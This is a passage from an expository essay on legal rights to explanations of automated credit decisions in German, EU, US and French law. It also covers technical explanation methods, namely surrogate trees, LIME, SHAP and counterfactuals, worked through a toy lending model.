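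The Federal Court held that the right to an explanation arises only if a company's decision depended substantially on the score and significantly affected the person. Claimants must prove this, but the court made it easier because few people can find out how a bank reaches its decisions. They only need to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company made an unfavourable decision around the same time. A court will then presume that the score was decisive. According to *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* (2026), SCHUFA can rebut the presumption, so a refusal doesn't automatically lead to an explanation.

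The presumption helps people prove that a score mattered, but not find out how it was produced. The Federal Court considered SCHUFA's 2023 letters inadequate to explain this, if the right to information turns out to exist. But it sent all four cases back to Dresden without specifying what an adequate letter would contain. Presse Augsburg reports in *Bundesgerichtshof hebt Urteil zu Schufa-Auskunftspflichten auf* that the claimants may correct defects in their claims, and that the appeal court must then decide how far the right extends. Whether SCHUFA has to disclose the weights therefore remains open.

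At the hearing, which dpa-AFX covered in *Bundesgerichtshof prüft Transparenz beim Schufa-Score*, the claimants' lawyer, Axel Rinkler, had argued for a broader right to a preventive explanation, so that people could correct errors in a score before a bank refused them a loan. This is close to Vaassen and Vredenburgh's argument from planning. The judgments leave little room for it, because someone who has not yet suffered a disadvantage, such as the student in Vaassen's example who has to plan before applying for anything, cannot use this right to learn how the score works.

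A new provision in Germany's data protection act may change this. From 20 November 2026, it will oblige SCHUFA to explain transparently how it calculates scores. Reuters, in *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026), notes that the provision applies even if a score has had no negative consequence for a loan or a tenancy, but leaves open whether it will lead to new litigation. If courts read it this way, people in Germany will be able to ask about their scores before they apply for a loan.

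The legislature also wanted to restrict what goes into a score. The industry association Bitkom (2026) objected that the February draft banned the use of address data without exception. But a complex model may reconstruct the banned information from other data, as it may with race.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The GDPR right applies only when a decision is solely automated or a score largely determines it. At many employers and banks, a person considers a model's output along with other factors. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant for these cases. It lets a person ask an organisation to explain a decision it made on the basis of output from certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The systems covered include those that assess creditworthiness or select job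 applicants, but not those used in critical infrastructure.

An explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act must be clear and meaningful, and it must cover the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 covers more decisions than the GDPR right does, but it requires less explanation of the model. A bank might comply by saying that its two grounds for refusal were the score and a missing payslip. Article 86 does not expressly require the bank to explain the principles by which the system turned the applicant's data into a score. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so Article 15 of the GDPR continues to govern cases like CK's.

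The starting date of the right to an explanation under Article 86 is unclear. Most of the AI Act was to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed the duties for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, among the remedies, and the Commission's proposal for the delay did not list it, so read literally it has applied since August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the proposal did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The proposal also postponed suppliers' duty to give the organisations that use their systems information relevant to explaining the output, and a bank that buys a model might not be able to answer a request without that information. In practice, December 2027 is the safer date to assume, although a court could decide that the right applied earlier.

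### Principal reasons in US lending

Since the 1970s, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required a lender that turns down an applicant to give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, these must be the principal reasons for the refusal. A lender may not say merely that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. According to the regulation's official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful.

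This duty covers any refusal, whether a person or a model made the decision, and the applicant doesn't have to prove that a score was decisive. But it requires much less than a description of a procedure. Under the commentary, a lender must state which factors counted against the applicant, but not how or why they did, and the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered.

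For a traditional points system, the commentary describes a way to find them. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among, for example, all applicants:

shortfall on a factor = average points on that factor − applicant's points on that factor

Suppose applicants average 40 points for their level of debt and 25 for length of employment, and one applicant gets 10 and 20. The shortfalls are 30 and 5, so the lender gives debt as the principal reason. The method works because the points for each factor don't depend on the other factors, which is not true of the lender's three-input model. With such a model, a lender needs another measure of how much each input contributed, and different measures may produce different principal reasons.

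The commentary also requires a lender to disclose the actual reason even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness, such as the age of a car. The lender should arguably list "steady income" among its reasons for the applicant in row 3, even though the applicant would find that baffling.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, stated in a 2022 circular that a lender may not use a complex model if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. The bureau added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible for less interpretable models. In a second circular in 2023, it warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on its sample form. For example, if a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where they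 shop, "purchasing history" is probably too vague.

The circulars interpret the law and cannot create new duties. The bureau could withdraw them without changing the act, which would still require specific reasons. Lenders would then lose the regulator's explicit statement that complexity is no defence and its warning about approximations. On that point the bureau was clearer than the Court of Justice, which never considered what a company should do if it cannot establish how accurate its explanation is.

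### The French limit on self-learning systems

France's Constitutional Council went further in June 2018, although only for public bodies. Parliament had passed a law that allowed the administration to base some decisions about individuals entirely on an algorithm. Senators challenged it, partly because a self-learning system might apply rules that no authority had set. The Council upheld the law (decision 2018-765 DC) but attached conditions. The authority must tell people that it used an algorithm and, on request, describe its main characteristics. If disclosing the principles on which the algorithm works would reveal a legally protected secret, the authority may not rely on the algorithm alone.

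The Council also held that officials must have enough control over the system and its development to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it was applied in their case. It therefore concluded that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

This wording still allows some machine learning in French administration. A network that learns from past cases, passes its tests and then stays fixed does not revise its rules while in use, and officials can validate each new version before they adopt it. The network must still meet the requirement of a detailed explanation, which is probably harder. The Court of Justice asks for a concise explanation, so a company might satisfy it with a few well-chosen counterfactuals. A French authority that could offer only a rough summary of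 its model would struggle to claim that it had explained the decision in detail. It could avoid the problem by having an official make the final decision, since the requirement applies only where the algorithm is the sole basis for the decision, but the citizen gains very little if the official simply confirms the output.

### Legal experts and standard explanations

State and colleagues asked legal experts whether explanations from common post-hoc methods would satisfy the GDPR. They contacted about thirty specialists and obtained nine usable questionnaires and six half-hour interviews. Each expert played a legal adviser at a bank that had refused a loan. The bank's model was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. It was trained on real German credit data and was right in 81.5% of the test cases.

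The experts saw explanations of two refusals, one of a customer whom the model had correctly classed as high-risk and one of a customer whom it had classed wrongly. There were four kinds of explanation:

- *Global SHAP* gave a chart of how much each input matters to the model on average.
- *Local SHAP* charted how much each input contributed to this customer's result.
- *DiCE* listed two altered versions of the customer's data that would have led to approval.
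- *LORE* stated a rule behind the refusal and another rule that would have led to approval.

Every expert assessed global SHAP and two of the other three methods, chosen at random. As a result, only four people assessed LORE, and the comparisons between the methods are based on very few answers.

None of the methods clearly complied. The experts thought global SHAP unhelpful because it contained nothing about the customer's own case. They were evenly split on whether local SHAP would enable a customer to contest the refusal, and several found the charts confusing. Opinions on LORE ranged from hardly helpful to clearer than the rest. Most of the experts preferred explanations of the individual decision to the global one, although two wanted both when interviewed. They also asked for plain text alongside the charts. Ordinary borrowers would probably struggle with the charts too, since even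 specialists in this area of law found them confusing.

The results for DiCE are the most relevant to the judgment in CK's case, because DiCE provides the kind of information that the Court of Justice thought might be sufficient. A small majority considered it suitable for contesting a decision, but the experts considered it inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. One remarked that it might make a customer happy, because it showed how to improve a later application, but did nothing to help assess the risk of discrimination. A counterfactual may therefore be more useful to a borrower who wants the loan than to one who suspects the lender of refusing it on improper grounds.

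The experts gave much the same answers for the wrongly refused customer as for the correctly refused one. One said they needed to know how the model worked, whatever the outcome. In two interviews, participants also wanted a justification from the bank, because they could not tell from how the model reached a result whether the law permitted that result. Selbst and Barocas make a similar point about rules that people know but cannot see a reason for.

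State and colleagues present these as the opinions of selected experts and don't claim that they hold generally. They assumed that the bank's explanations accurately described the model, so the experts were judging whether a customer could understand and use them. A real bank would still have to show that its explanations described what its model had done.

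## Extracting simpler rules that imitate the whole model

A company that cannot state the rule its black box follows can train a second model, called a surrogate, to imitate the black box across all the cases the black box handles. The surrogate might be a small decision tree, a list of if-then rules or a short formula, so that the company can state its rule. If the imitation were close enough, someone planning an application or looking for discrimination could read the surrogate instead of the original.

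### Training on the model's own outputs

The basic procedure takes only a few lines of code, as *ReasonX* (2026) shows for a neural network. The developer runs the finished network on a set of inputs, records its outputs, and fits a decision tree, called a surrogate, to those outputs instead of to the true answers. A lender's surrogate is therefore trained on which applicants the model approved rather than on which borrowers repaid. The developer then runs both models on new applicants and counts how often they agree. The applicants must be new because a large enough tree can memorise the outputs it was trained on.

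Somebody also has to decide how long the surrogate may be. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes the aim, in effect, as finding the surrogate with the lowest total of

mismatch with the black box + λ × complexity of the surrogate

Complexity might be the number of rules or the depth of a tree, and λ sets the penalty for adding to it. A high penalty produces a short surrogate that leaves out exceptions. The right penalty depends on who will read the result, so the black box doesn't determine it.

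Suppose the lender allows only one yes/no question. Two surrogates then do equally well:

| Row | Inputs that are "yes" | Model | "Approve if low debt" | "Approve if guarantor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | income, low debt, guarantor | approve | approve | approve |
| 2 | income, low debt | approve | approve | refuse (wrong) |
| 3 (the applicant) | income, guarantor | refuse | refuse | approve (wrong) |
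| 4 | income | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 5 | low debt, guarantor | approve | approve | approve |
| 6 | low debt | refuse | approve (wrong) | refuse |
| 7 | guarantor | approve | refuse (wrong) | approve |
| 8 | none | refuse | refuse | refuse |

Each rule matches the model on six of the eight rows, but the two rules disagree with each other on four, including the refused applicant's. Their fidelity scores are equal, so fidelity is no basis for choosing between them.

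A tree with two levels of questions is a perfect surrogate, matching the model on all eight rows. The first question is whether the applicant has a steady income. The second is about debt for applicants who do and about a guarantor for those who don't. The tree is short enough to print on the application form.

CART, a standard tree-building algorithm, would miss it, however. The algorithm adds one question at a time, choosing the one that best separates approvals from refusals. It can measure how mixed a group is by 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of the group that the model approves. The eight rows together score 0.5. Splitting them by either debt or guarantor gives one group with three approvals out of four and another with one out of four, and both groups score 0.375. Splitting by income leaves two approvals out of four in each group, so the score stays at 0.5 and income looks useless.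 CART therefore starts with debt or guarantor, and then no second-level questions can match the model on more than six rows. It needs a third level to match all eight. A developer who stopped at two levels would see a fidelity of 75% and might wrongly conclude that the model had no short rule.

Algorithms that compare whole trees instead of single questions would find the short rule. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that existing methods for finding optimal trees can also produce surrogates if developers replace the true answers with the black box's outputs. These methods search far more candidates, which limits the size of the problems they can handle.

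### TREPAN

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik introduced TREPAN, a classic algorithm of this kind, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Each question in a decision tree divides the data, so only a few examples may be left to guide the later questions. TREPAN solves this problem by creating as many new examples as it needs, which it can do because the network will produce an output for any input.

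*X-TREPAN* (2015) describes how TREPAN builds its tree. The user sets a minimum number of examples for each point at which the tree might branch. If the minimum is 100 and only 12 past applicants reach a certain point, TREPAN queries the network 88 more times before choosing a question. It always extends the tree where doing so adds most to its fidelity, rather than completing one branch before starting the next. A user who stops it early therefore gets a small tree that has addressed the largest disagreements with the network first.

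TREPAN's questions can also take an "M-of-N" form, as *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) notes. The answer to such a question is yes if at least M of N conditions hold. An example of a 2-of-3 question is "Does the applicant have at least two of steady income, low debt and a guarantor?" Used alone as a rule, it matches the lender's model on six of the eight rows, like the two simpler rules, and would wrongly approve the applicant in row 3.

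Craven and Shavlik reported that the trees were comprehensible and imitated their networks with high fidelity. The method needs only the network's outputs, so an auditor with permission to run a lender's model could use it without seeing the model's weights. The invented examples may not resemble real people, in which case some of the tree's rules will cover applicants unlike any real ones.

A later algorithm, TREPAC, adds a statistical guarantee. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) describes the tree as "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that with high probability it rarely disagrees with the black box. For illustration, if a surrogate disagreed with the model on 1% of all cases, a random sample of 300 would contain at least one disagreement about 95% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. An auditor who finds none in 300 can therefore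 be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. But among 100,000 applicants, a rate just below 1% could still mean nearly a thousand disagreements, and the guarantee doesn't show which applicants are affected.

### Seventy-seven rules for a citation network

Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, extract rules from a model that classifies items in a network of links. One of their test sets, Cora, consists of 2,708 documents connected by citations. The model sorts each document into one of seven classes by adding up weighted scores for the words in it and in documents up to two links away. The method has three steps:

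1. For each document, it finds a set of words that is enough to fix the model's output even if any of the other words were missing. It does this by trying to drop each word in turn, and keeps the word only if another class could otherwise win.
2. It replaces the particular neighbouring documents with their distance, so that a condition might be "this word contributes from a document one link away".
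3. It fits a decision tree with at most twelve levels to the model's outputs, using these conditions as inputs, and turns each path through the tree into a rule.

On Cora, the resulting 77 rules matched the model on 90.7% of the test documents. Cavalcante and Rocha also ran a rival method, LogicXGNN, on the same model with the same depth limit. It produced 318 rules that matched the model on 78.6% of the documents. On two other citation networks, Cavalcante and Rocha's own method matched 83.5% of outputs with 72 rules on one and 99.9% with 31 rules on the other.

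This is a clear improvement on the rival, but the rules for Cora have eight conditions each on average, or about 620 conditions in total. A person could follow the rule that applies to one document but could hardly keep the whole set in mind. The ten rules with the widest coverage apply to about 80% of the documents, so a reader could learn only those but would miss the unusual cases.

A more serious problem is that the rules' conditions depend on the model's output, not just on the document. A word "contributes" only if it survived the first step, which starts from that output, so someone must run the model before applying the rules to a new document. The lender's equivalent would be a rule such as "refuse if high debt is among the facts that settled this application", which nobody could use before applying. This dependence may also make it easier for the tree to match the model's outputs.

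Cavalcante and Rocha acknowledge that the final rules carry no guarantee, although the word sets from the first step do. The model they explain is also simpler than most networks, because its scores are weighted sums. They suggest extending the method to other networks by first imitating those networks with a model of this type, which would add a second approximation.

### Who bears the errors

A fidelity of about 90% can hide a rule that fails badly for some people. Suppose that 80% of the lender's applicants have a steady income and that the four combinations of debt and guarantor are equally common in both groups. The debt rule is always right about people with an income and right half the time about people without one:

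fidelity of the debt rule = 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%

The guarantor rule now scores only 60%. With this mix of applicants, fidelity favors the debt rule, but only because it weights every applicant equally and most have a steady income. All of the debt rule's errors fall on the minority without one.

Something similar happens with real data. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found that surrogates generally had the worst fidelity to their models for demographic groups that were minorities in the data. One decision tree imitating a simple statistical model on a standard data set had an overall fidelity of 96.1%, with a gap of 2.9 percentage points between groups. A more flexible surrogate for the same model had no measurable gap, so part of the problem may be that small trees are too crude.

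Making explanations equally short for everyone can make this worse. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) observes that a model may rely on more information for one group than for another. A surrogate that gives both groups equally brief rules will then describe the model's decisions less accurately for one of them.

### Close to the model, far from the facts

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested surrogates for networks that predict amounts rather than yes/no outcomes. For such models, fidelity cannot be a count of identical outputs. Eshbaugh uses a measure called R²:

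R² = 1 − (average squared gap between surrogate and network) ÷ (variance of the network's outputs)

A perfect match scores 1, and a surrogate that always gives the network's average output scores 0. The same formula can compare any model's predictions with the true amounts.

On a public data set of medical insurance costs, Eshbaugh trained a small neural network and then fitted a linear surrogate to it, a formula that adds up weighted inputs. The surrogate matched the network's predictions with a fidelity of 0.92. Measured against the actual costs, the network scored 0.87 but the surrogate scored only 0.67, below the 0.78 of a linear model trained directly on the costs. Someone who wanted to know what drives insurance costs would have done better to use that directly trained model than the network and its surrogate.

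This doesn't make the surrogate a bad account of the network, since the two tasks are different. But the fit is looser than 0.92 suggests, because the typical gap between surrogate and network is √0.08, or about 28%, of the standard deviation of the network's predictions. If those predictions had a standard deviation of $10,000, the surrogate would typically be off by about $2,800. The experiment used one small network on one data set, so the size of the effect may differ for other networks and data sets.

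In another experiment, Eshbaugh trained the network on Californian house prices, using homes in the middle 80% of the income range, and tested the surrogate on the rest as well. Fidelity was about 0.65 in the middle range and fell to 0.29 for the lowest-income tenth. Some of this fall may come from the measure, since R² drops when the network's predictions vary less within a group. Lenders should still take the fall seriously, because they have repayment records only for applicants they accepted but must also use their models to assess people unlike them.

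The homes in the highest-income tenth show a different problem. The network was less reliable there than in the middle range, but fidelity was still about 0.65. The network predicted prices better than the surrogate did in the middle range, but worse in the top tenth.

### The same outputs from different facts

Rudin's complaint about ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS was that a surrogate can match a model's outputs without using the same inputs. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by comparing twelve ways of simplifying random forests on 67 public data sets and in 11 simulations. Forests suit this test because researchers can look up which inputs each tree uses, even when there are too many trees to read.

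The methods that best matched the forests' predictions often relied on different inputs. In one simulation, the outcome depended on a combination of two inputs, much as in the lender's model. RuleFit came closest to the forest's predictions but had low similarity in the inputs it used. Another method picks the most typical tree from the forest. It came closest to the forest's use of inputs in every simulation with yes/no or multi-class outcomes, but when the task was to predict amounts, it often matched the predictions poorly, and in one simulation the tree contained 671 decisions. The most compact method needed two to five decisions in the classification simulations but seldom matched the predictions best. Mairhöfer and colleagues recommend comparing several surrogates with different structures instead of relying on one.

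They also give methods credit for leaving out inputs that have no effect on the true outcome. This can be the wrong standard for an auditor, who wants to know if a lender's model has picked up irrelevant facts about people. In the simulation with the 671-decision tree, 92 of the 100 inputs were irrelevant to the outcome, and the typical tree used every one of them. A surrogate that omitted the irrelevant inputs would describe the simulated world better and the forest worse.

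For neural networks, nobody can look up in this way which facts the model relies on. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and found no agreed set of measures. One reason they give is that checking an explanation directly would require knowing how the model reasons internally. When an explanation looks odd, people can't tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault. Some researchers try to find out by intervening inside the network, which requires far more access than a fidelity test.

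### Rudin's argument from imperfect fidelity

Rudin objects that a surrogate that always agreed with the black box would make the black box unnecessary, and that any other surrogate is sometimes wrong. She adds that people usually don't know when it is wrong, so they can't trust any of its explanations, or the black box itself. She concludes that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

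Her claim that explanations of a real black box "cannot have perfect fidelity" is too strong. A network with thousands of weights could compute the lender's rule exactly, and the income-first tree would then match it everywhere. Random forests always have exact surrogates. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* reports that Vidal and Schiffer (2020) showed how to turn any random forest into the smallest single decision tree with identical outputs.

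Rudin would reply that a model with a short exact surrogate was interpretable all along. Even so, the extraction would have succeeded, and everyone already refused a loan would get a true account of the rule used. Either way, the lender should adopt the tree and retire the network. However, the smallest exact tree for a large forest may be too big to read. Finding it is also NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as forests grow.

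People need not distrust every explanation from an imperfect surrogate equally. The lender can run both models on one person's data and see whether they agree. But even when they agree, the explanation can mislead, as row 8 shows. The person in that row has no steady income, high debt and no guarantor. The model and the debt rule both refuse the loan, which suggests that high debt is to blame. If the person pays off the debt, they move to row 6, and the model still refuses them.

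Among people without a steady income, the debt rule matches the model in rows 5 and 8, although debt doesn't affect the model's output in either. So the rule matches the model on six rows but identifies what the outcome depends on in only four. Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations, and either term would describe the debt rule more accurately.

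### Explanations as idealisations

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, grants that surrogates work differently from the models they imitate and sometimes give different outputs. He denies that this prevents them from providing understanding, because scientists routinely learn from models that are partly false. His main example is the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas to the amount of gas n, with a constant R. Although the law ignores the interactions between molecules, it is nearly right in many conditions, and students who learn it understand gases better.

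Fleisher argues that such idealisations have three benefits. They make a model simple enough to grasp, they indicate that certain factors hardly matter by setting them to zero, and they leave out some real causes so that people can see a pattern that interests them. He finds all three in LIME, which fits a surrogate around a single case. He concludes that people should judge explanation methods as they judge scientific models, by evidence such as successful predictions. He admits that many current methods may not meet this standard, partly because different methods identify different inputs as important. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, likewise points out that scientific explanations have never had to be strictly true, but looks for a way to separate legitimate idealisation from deception.

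This is a good reason to think an imperfect surrogate can still be informative. A regulator who learned the debt rule would know something true and useful about how the lender treats most of its applicants. But physicists know fairly well when the gas law fails, whereas a company may know only its surrogate's average fidelity. The company can find out where the surrogate fails by comparing the two models on many kinds of applicant, and *Context-Adaptive Inference* advises developers to flag the regions where a surrogate for the whole model is unreliable. For the debt rule, this would produce the statement "for people with a steady income, we approve if debt is low", which is no longer an idealisation because it is exactly true.

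But it doesn't help people without an income, and the unqualified rule is worse for them. The person in row 6 has low debt and reads that this is enough, but the model refuses them, so they can at least see that something is wrong. The person in row 7 has high debt and a guarantor, and the model would have approved them, but they read the rule and don't apply. Nobody will correct this mistake, because the lender has no application to review.

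People whose cases the surrogate gets wrong have grounds for complaint. Fleisher himself says that when a lender gives an applicant reasons for a refusal, the reasons must be true. If the lender blames a low income, then income must have driven the decision. His defence of idealisation therefore supports using surrogates to understand a model in general, but not to give reasons to someone in a region where the surrogate is wrong. The lender could truthfully tell such a person that its published rule doesn't cover them. To give them a reason, it would have to examine how the model behaves on their own data.

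## Explaining one decision at a time

A lender that has to explain one refusal can study only how the model treats applicants similar to the one it refused. In *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018) expect this to be easier than imitating the whole model. They argue that the boundary between approvals and refusals may be very complex overall but is probably simple near any one applicant. If it were complex around every applicant, the model would probably have memorised its training data and would do badly on new applicants.

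The lender's model refuses the applicant in row 3, who has a steady income, high debt and a guarantor, but would approve the same person without the steady income. Four common methods explain this refusal differently, and none of the differences comes from an arithmetic error.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a surrogate to the model's behaviour around one case. It needs only the details of that case and permission to run the model. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, describe three steps:

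1. Create many altered copies of the applicant's data by changing inputs at random, and record the model's output for each copy.
2. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the applicant.
3. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one, to these outputs, so that a mismatch on a close copy counts for more than a mismatch on a distant one.

A common formula for the weight is

weight = exp(−distance² ÷ σ²)

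where σ, the kernel width, sets how far the neighbourhood extends. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the squared distance between two applicants is the number of inputs on which they differ, so every difference reduces the weight by the same factor.

The lender's model has only eight possible applicants, so LIME can use all of them instead of a random sample. Suppose each difference halves the weight. Row 3 itself then has a weight of 1. Rows 1, 4 and 7 differ from it in one input and have a weight of ½, rows 2, 5 and 8 have ¼, and row 6, which differs in every input, has ⅛. The linear model that fits best is

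score = 0.22 − 0.33 × I + 0.67 × D + 0.33 × G

According to this formula, a steady income counts against the applicant, low debt would help a lot, and a guarantor helps somewhat. If a score above 0.5 means approval, the formula matches the model on seven rows and is wrong only on row 6, which describes the person least like the applicant. No points system can do better, because none can match the model on every row.

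But the numbers change with the kernel width. The last column below shows how well each formula fits, measured by R² using the row weights.

| Factor applied to the weight for each difference | Steady income | Low debt | Guarantor | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all rows count equally) | 0 | +0.50 | +0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1/2 | −0.33 | +0.67 | +0.33 | 0.60 |
| 1/10 | −0.82 | +0.91 | +0.09 | 0.90 |

With equal weights, income seems to make no difference, for the same reason that comparing average approval rates would miss its effect. With the narrowest neighbourhood, income matters almost as much as debt, and the guarantor hardly matters. The narrowest neighbourhood also gives the best fit here, but developers can't simply choose the smallest width. A random forest's output often stays the same when an amount changes slightly, so a very small neighbourhood may contain only refusals, leaving no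 variation in outcomes for LIME to explain.

### Closer local fits

In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) argue that LIME has low fidelity because it draws its copies from the entire range of possible inputs, so many are far from the applicant, and because a linear formula can't follow a curved boundary. They also consider LIME's default kernel width, ¾√n for n inputs, too large to be local. With the lender's three inputs, the width would be about 1.3, and the weighting formula above would still give row 6 about a sixth of the applicant's own weight.

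Their alternative, HF-LIME, draws its copies from a ball around the applicant and fits a surrogate made of terms such as

max(0, debt − t)

This term is zero until debt reaches the threshold t and then rises in a straight line. By adding and multiplying such terms, the surrogate can follow bends and interactions. Shrestha and colleagues tested it on five public data sets with three kinds of black box. On average, its typical error in reproducing the black box's probabilities was 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than that of LEMON, an earlier method that uses the same kind of sampling with a linear surrogate.

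The size of the gain varied widely. For a random forest trained on wine data, with LIME's default width, the typical error was 0.38 for LIME, 0.12 for LEMON and 0.07 for HF-LIME. An error of 0.38 in a probability makes an explanation nearly worthless. For a neural network trained on diabetes data, with a width of 1, the error fell only from 0.068 with LIME to 0.055 with HF-LIME. The test points came from the same kind of ball as HF-LIME's training copies, which probably gave HF-LIME an advantage over LIME. LEMON had that advantage too, so comparing HF-LIME with LEMON is a fairer test of the new surrogate.

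Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, one of whom works at the French bank Crédit Lyonnais, use a decision tree as the surrogate instead. They fit the tree to the neighbourhood, replace its sharp yes/no splits with gradual ones, and adjust these in small steps, as in training a neural network. They report higher fidelity than the usual LIME surrogates on several data sets. They also measure how similar the explanations are across repeated runs, because LIME draws its copies at random and may give the same applicant different numbers each time.

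Higher fidelity doesn't necessarily give the applicant a better explanation. A formula that may multiply inputs can match the lender's model on all eight rows:

output = G + I × D − I × G

But HF-LIME then combines all the terms involving an input into a single contribution. An applicant who sees just these totals can't tell that a guarantor matters only for applicants without a steady income, even if the surrogate has captured that fact.

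### SHAP

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a game among its players. SHAP treats the applicant's inputs as the players and divides among them the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, set out the calculation. It starts from a quantity v(S), the average output over everyone who shares a set S of the applicant's facts. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the lender's table gives these values:

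| Known facts (S) | Rows that share them | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1–8 | 0.5 |
| steady income | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.5 |
| high debt | 3, 4, 7, 8 | 0.25 |
| guarantor | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0.75 |
| steady income, high debt | 3, 4 | 0 |
| steady income, guarantor | 1, 3 | 0.5 |
| high debt, guarantor | 3, 7 | 0.5 |
| all three | 3 | 0 |

The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

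where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, n is the number of inputs and |S| is the number of facts in S. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a reading that is easier to follow. Someone reveals the applicant's facts one at a time in a random order and notes how much each fact changes the average. The Shapley value is the expected change over all orders. Three inputs have six orders:

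| Order | Income | Debt | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, debt, guarantor | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| income, guarantor, debt | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| debt, income, guarantor | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| debt, guarantor, income | −0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| guarantor, income, debt | −0.25 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| guarantor, debt, income | −0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| **Average** | **−0.25** | **−0.375** | **+0.125** |

In the order "debt, guarantor, income", for example, the average starts at 0.5. High debt lowers it to 0.25, the guarantor raises it to 0.5, and the steady income lowers it to 0. The averages in the bottom row lead from the base rate to the refusal:

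0.5 − 0.25 − 0.375 + 0.125 = 0

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that no other attribution method combines this property with three others: inputs that contribute equally get equal scores, an input's score for the sum of two models is the sum of its scores for each model, and an input that never changes the output scores zero.

The guarantor made no difference to this refusal, since the model also refuses the person in row 4, who differs from the applicant only in having no guarantor. The guarantor still scores +0.125 because it comes before income in half of the orders, when the average still includes people without a steady income, whom a guarantor helps.

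The scores also depend on who else applies. If 80% of applicants have a steady income, as in the earlier example about surrogates, the same calculation gives scores of −0.10 for income, −0.45 for debt and +0.05 for the guarantor. Neither the model nor the applicant has changed, but a lender that reports only large scores might now leave income out of its explanation.

Developers must also choose how to average over correlated inputs. Suppose the lender's records include a postcode that the model ignores, and people in the applicant's area tend to have high debt. If the developer averages over people who live there, knowing the postcode lowers the expected output, so the postcode gets a negative score. If the developer fixes the postcode and fills in the other inputs from the whole population, the postcode scores zero. An auditor who wants to know which inputs a model uses needs this second,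 "interventional" average. *Null importance* (2026) proves that, with this average, an input scores zero if changing it has no effect on the model's expected output. It doesn't follow that an input that scores zero has no effect.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation requires a search for the smallest change to the applicant's data that leads to a different outcome. Sandra Wachter and colleagues, who introduced the method to this field in 2017, wrote the search as an optimisation problem, which *ReasonX* restates:

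minimise over x′ the maximum over λ of: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's data, x′ an altered version, f(x′) the model's output for it, y′ the outcome the applicant wants, and d a measure of distance. λ sets the penalty for the wrong outcome. As λ grows, the penalty rules out any version that would still be refused, so the search ends at the closest version that would be approved.

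For the applicant in row 3, the versions with low debt (row 1) and without a steady income (row 7) are equally close under the formula, because each changes one input. A developer can ask for several different counterfactuals, as the DiCE method does, or add conditions, such as allowing only changes that people can make. The developer can also count losing an income as a larger change than repaying a debt. That would be reasonable if the only aim were to give advice, but the search would then return only the version with low debt.

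A counterfactual describes a change to the data, which may differ from what happens when a person acts on it. Someone who pays off a debt with their savings also reduces their savings, and a model with more inputs might take both changes into account.

### Sufficient reasons and anchors

A set of facts is sufficient for a refusal if the model refuses every possible applicant who shares them. A sufficient reason is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any fact is removed. In the table of v(S), the sufficient sets are the two with an average of 0, "steady income, high debt" and "all three". The second set is still sufficient without the fact about the guarantor, so the applicant's only sufficient reason is "steady income, high debt".

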